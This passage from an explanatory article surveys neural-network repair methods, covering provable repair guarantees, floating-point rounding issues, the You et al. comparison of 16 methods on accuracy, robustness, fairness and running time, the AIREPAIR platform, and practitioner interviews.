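Fu and Li measured the same effect on a digit classifier after correcting 100 misclassified digits. For each training and test image, they took the largest change in any class's score, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and then averaged these changes. The average was 0.0011 for REASSURE and 0.0916 for PRDNN, although PRDNN had made the smallest possible change to the layer's parameters. It was only 0.0084 for retraining on the full training data, which puts no limit on how far the weights move, and 0.2383 for fine-tuning on the failures alone.

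A guarantee also ensures only that the repaired network meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. If the correct output at x = 2 is 0.7, every repair in the table is wrong there. The specification also doesn't cover x = 0, so a repair that changes the output there by 0.47 is as valid as one that leaves it at 0.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs behind these methods use real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof for PRDNN assumes the linear-programming solver's answer is exact, but numerical solvers usually treat a constraint as met if the violation is below a small tolerance.

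Because of rounding, even the simplest repair here can be proven correct and still hold on one computer but fail on another. In exact arithmetic, w1 = 1.2 gives an output of 0.4 at x = 2, because 1.2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.4. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the stored value nearest to 1.2 is slightly too small, so the computed output is 0.3999999999999999 and the network breaks its specification by about 10⁻¹⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, the stored weight is slightly too large, so the output is about 0.4000001, which meets the specification.

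Minimal repairs are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they usually stop exactly at the edge of the allowed set. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in a score is harmless in itself, but it can matter when a requirement compares two scores. Requirements on a classifier's label usually allow ties, so a minimal repair can leave the right class tied with another, and rounding then determines which label the network returns.

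A simple precaution is to require a margin, such as 0.401 instead of 0.4. The margin must exceed the accumulated rounding error, which an engineer would need to bound for the specific network and hardware. Verifying the repaired network helps only if the verifier also accounts for rounding.

### Sixteen methods under one protocol

The repair papers' experiments are hard to compare because they use different networks, datasets and measures. Some also use test images for the repair or select the best repaired network by its test results. A study by You et al., presented at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), tested 16 methods under one protocol.

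The survey covers 36 methods, of which the comparison tested 16. It excluded one because of its age and 19 because the code was unavailable or the method couldn't be reproduced or adapted. Of the 16 tested, six work on the whole model, two on layers and eight on neurons. The five test networks were image classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer network for MNIST digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet photographs. The other three classified faces (UTKFace), CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images.

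You et al. used separate sets of images for repair, for testing and for choosing between repaired networks (the validation images). They ran each method three times on each dataset. Accuracy changes in the table are relative to the original accuracy. The last column is the share of all test images that the network classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly afterwards.

| Level | Methods | Ran on all five datasets | Average accuracy change | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
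| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 6 | 3 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 0 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 5 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

You et al. conclude that model-level methods, which retrain or fine-tune the whole network, correct errors best. But they don't count a run as successful if it lowers accuracy by more than 10%, and all five such runs used model-level methods. Their count of 63 cases leaves these runs out, and the averages probably do too. Including each of the five as a 10% loss would lower the model-level average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, the worst of the three. An engineer who checks the result on validation images would reject such a repair, so the higher average is fair for a careful user, who still risks a failed attempt.

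Other methods couldn't run on some networks. REASSURE, as tested, needed at least three consecutive fully connected layers, which only two of the five networks had. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on the ImageNet network. VeRe ran only on CIFAR-10, because it currently requires fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

In just 11 of the 63 cases, a method corrected more than 5% of the errors with no fall in accuracy, and ten of these involved model-level methods. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspect weights, preserved accuracy on all five datasets but corrected no errors on four of them.

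Results were also worse on larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of the errors on MNIST and raised accuracy by 1.18%. On CIFAR-10S it corrected 2.62% and lowered accuracy by 0.66%. Its ImageNet run was one of the five that failed. Arachne corrected only about 0.3% of the errors on ImageNet.

### Effects on robustness, fairness and correct answers

Methods that correct many errors also tend to introduce many new ones. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections do less damage, corrected 36.49% of the errors on CIFAR-10S but introduced new errors on about 12.4% of the test images. The original network was wrong on about a third of those images, so the corrections amounted to roughly 12.6% of the test set, and overall accuracy barely changed. Such a repair could be worse than none for a doctor who has learned where a diagnostic model is reliable, because the new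 errors may occur in cases where the doctor trusts it.

You et al. measured robustness by how often an attack could change a correct answer. On MNIST, Apricot reduced the attack's success rate by about 70% and Editable Training by about 80%. HUDD, which retrains on images resembling typical failures, made attacks more successful on every dataset, though it was among the best methods for accuracy.

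The fairness tests compared true-positive and false-positive rates between two groups, defined by race in the face dataset and by colour or grey images in CIFAR-10S. INNER, which adjusts a network's internal features on failing inputs to resemble those on normal inputs, reduced the gap between groups by 33.66% on faces and 8.23% on CIFAR-10S. But on MNIST it raised the attack's success rate by 23%, to 99.7%.

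3M-DNN had the worst fairness result, widening the gap on faces by 44.06%, from about 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. On CIFAR-10S, it left the gap almost unchanged. You et al. advise against layer-level methods where fairness matters, but this advice is based on 3M-DNN alone, because REASSURE couldn't run on either fairness dataset.

Voting between the original and repaired networks can reduce side effects. You et al. tried five ways of combining the two, including averaging their confidence scores. In the example they report in detail, a face classifier repaired with Apricot, this reduced side effects on all three measures while keeping accuracy fairly high. Voting requires running both networks on every input. It would also remove the guarantee of a provable repair, because the original network's output could override the repaired one's on the inputs that needed correction.

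### Running times

The methods differ far more in repair time than in their effect on accuracy. The table gives average times for seven of the methods. I-REPAIR uses gradients to find suspect weights and fine-tunes only those.

| Method | Level | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REASSURE | Layer | 13 seconds | 4 minutes | Not applicable |
| 3M-DNN | Layer | 17 seconds | 49 seconds | Out of memory |
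| INNER | Neuron | 35 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
| HUDD | Model | 1 minute | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| Arachne | Neuron | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 8 hours |
| I-REPAIR | Neuron | 17 minutes | 36 minutes | 145 hours |
| Apricot | Model | 14 hours | 227 hours | Accuracy fell by over 10% |

Apricot is slow because it has to train 20 sub-models. The layer-level methods are fast on small networks, but You et al. had to limit 3M-DNN to changing one part of each network because its verifier needs so much computation. Its running times and corrections therefore don't reflect the full method.

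### What the ICSE study does not measure

The study measures how well methods correct labelled errors, not whether the repaired network meets a specification. A repaired network could score well and still break a safety rule throughout a region of inputs. PRDNN and APRNN appear in the survey but not in the experiments, and ProRepair and PREPARED appear in neither. The results therefore provide little evidence about provable repair.

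The measure of success also puts REASSURE at a disadvantage. You et al. measure generalization by counting corrections on test images that the repair didn't use. REASSURE guarantees repairs on the listed inputs and is designed to leave distant ones alone, but this measure captures neither property. All five tasks are image classification, so the study offers no evidence about controllers or language models.

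### AIREPAIR, an earlier common platform

Song and colleagues built AIREPAIR, a platform that runs several repair tools on the same network, and used it to test five methods on 11 networks and four datasets. On three networks for CIFAR-100 photographs, Apricot raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points and DeepRepair by 11 to 21. But these networks started at 44% to 47% accuracy, so further training alone might have helped them. On the CIFAR-10 networks, which started above 91%, Apricot lowered accuracy every time and DeepRepair lowered it in two of three cases.

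Starting accuracy also affects comparisons between the two studies, because a more accurate network has fewer errors left to correct. On MNIST, Apricot added 0.06 percentage points to the network in the AIREPAIR study, which started at 99.45% accuracy, and about 1.2 points to the network tested by You and colleagues, which started at 97.90%.

Song and colleagues found no single best method. They advise trying direct weight modification first on simple networks, whereas You and colleagues favour model-level methods. The disagreement is partly about classification, because the two studies put Apricot in different groups. You and colleagues also recommend Apricot for small networks, if time permits.

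### What practitioners use

In a 2025 interview study cited by You et al., practitioners said they did not adopt repair methods because they lacked confidence in results from inconsistent experiments and feared that a repair would damage robustness, fairness or existing correct behaviour.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked what people do instead. Their recruitment survey drew 228 responses, but they had conducted only four interviews when they published these preliminary findings. All four interviewees were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience, so the answers can't represent industry as a whole.

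The interviewees tracked training with logging tools such as Comet ML and Weights & Biases, and some relied on print statements or their own scripts. When something went wrong, they checked the input data, adjusted training settings or retrained. One interviewee found that a model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded like they came from a particular ethnic group, so they collected more data with such names and retrained it. Another preferred to ask ChatGPT for debugging code and refine it through further prompts.

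The interviewees wanted tools that would suggest remedies, such as lowering the learning rate when the test loss keeps rising. But they were sceptical of a single tool that would test, debug and repair a network automatically. One argued that the more such a tool tries to do, the more assumptions it needs, and the sooner one of them will fail.
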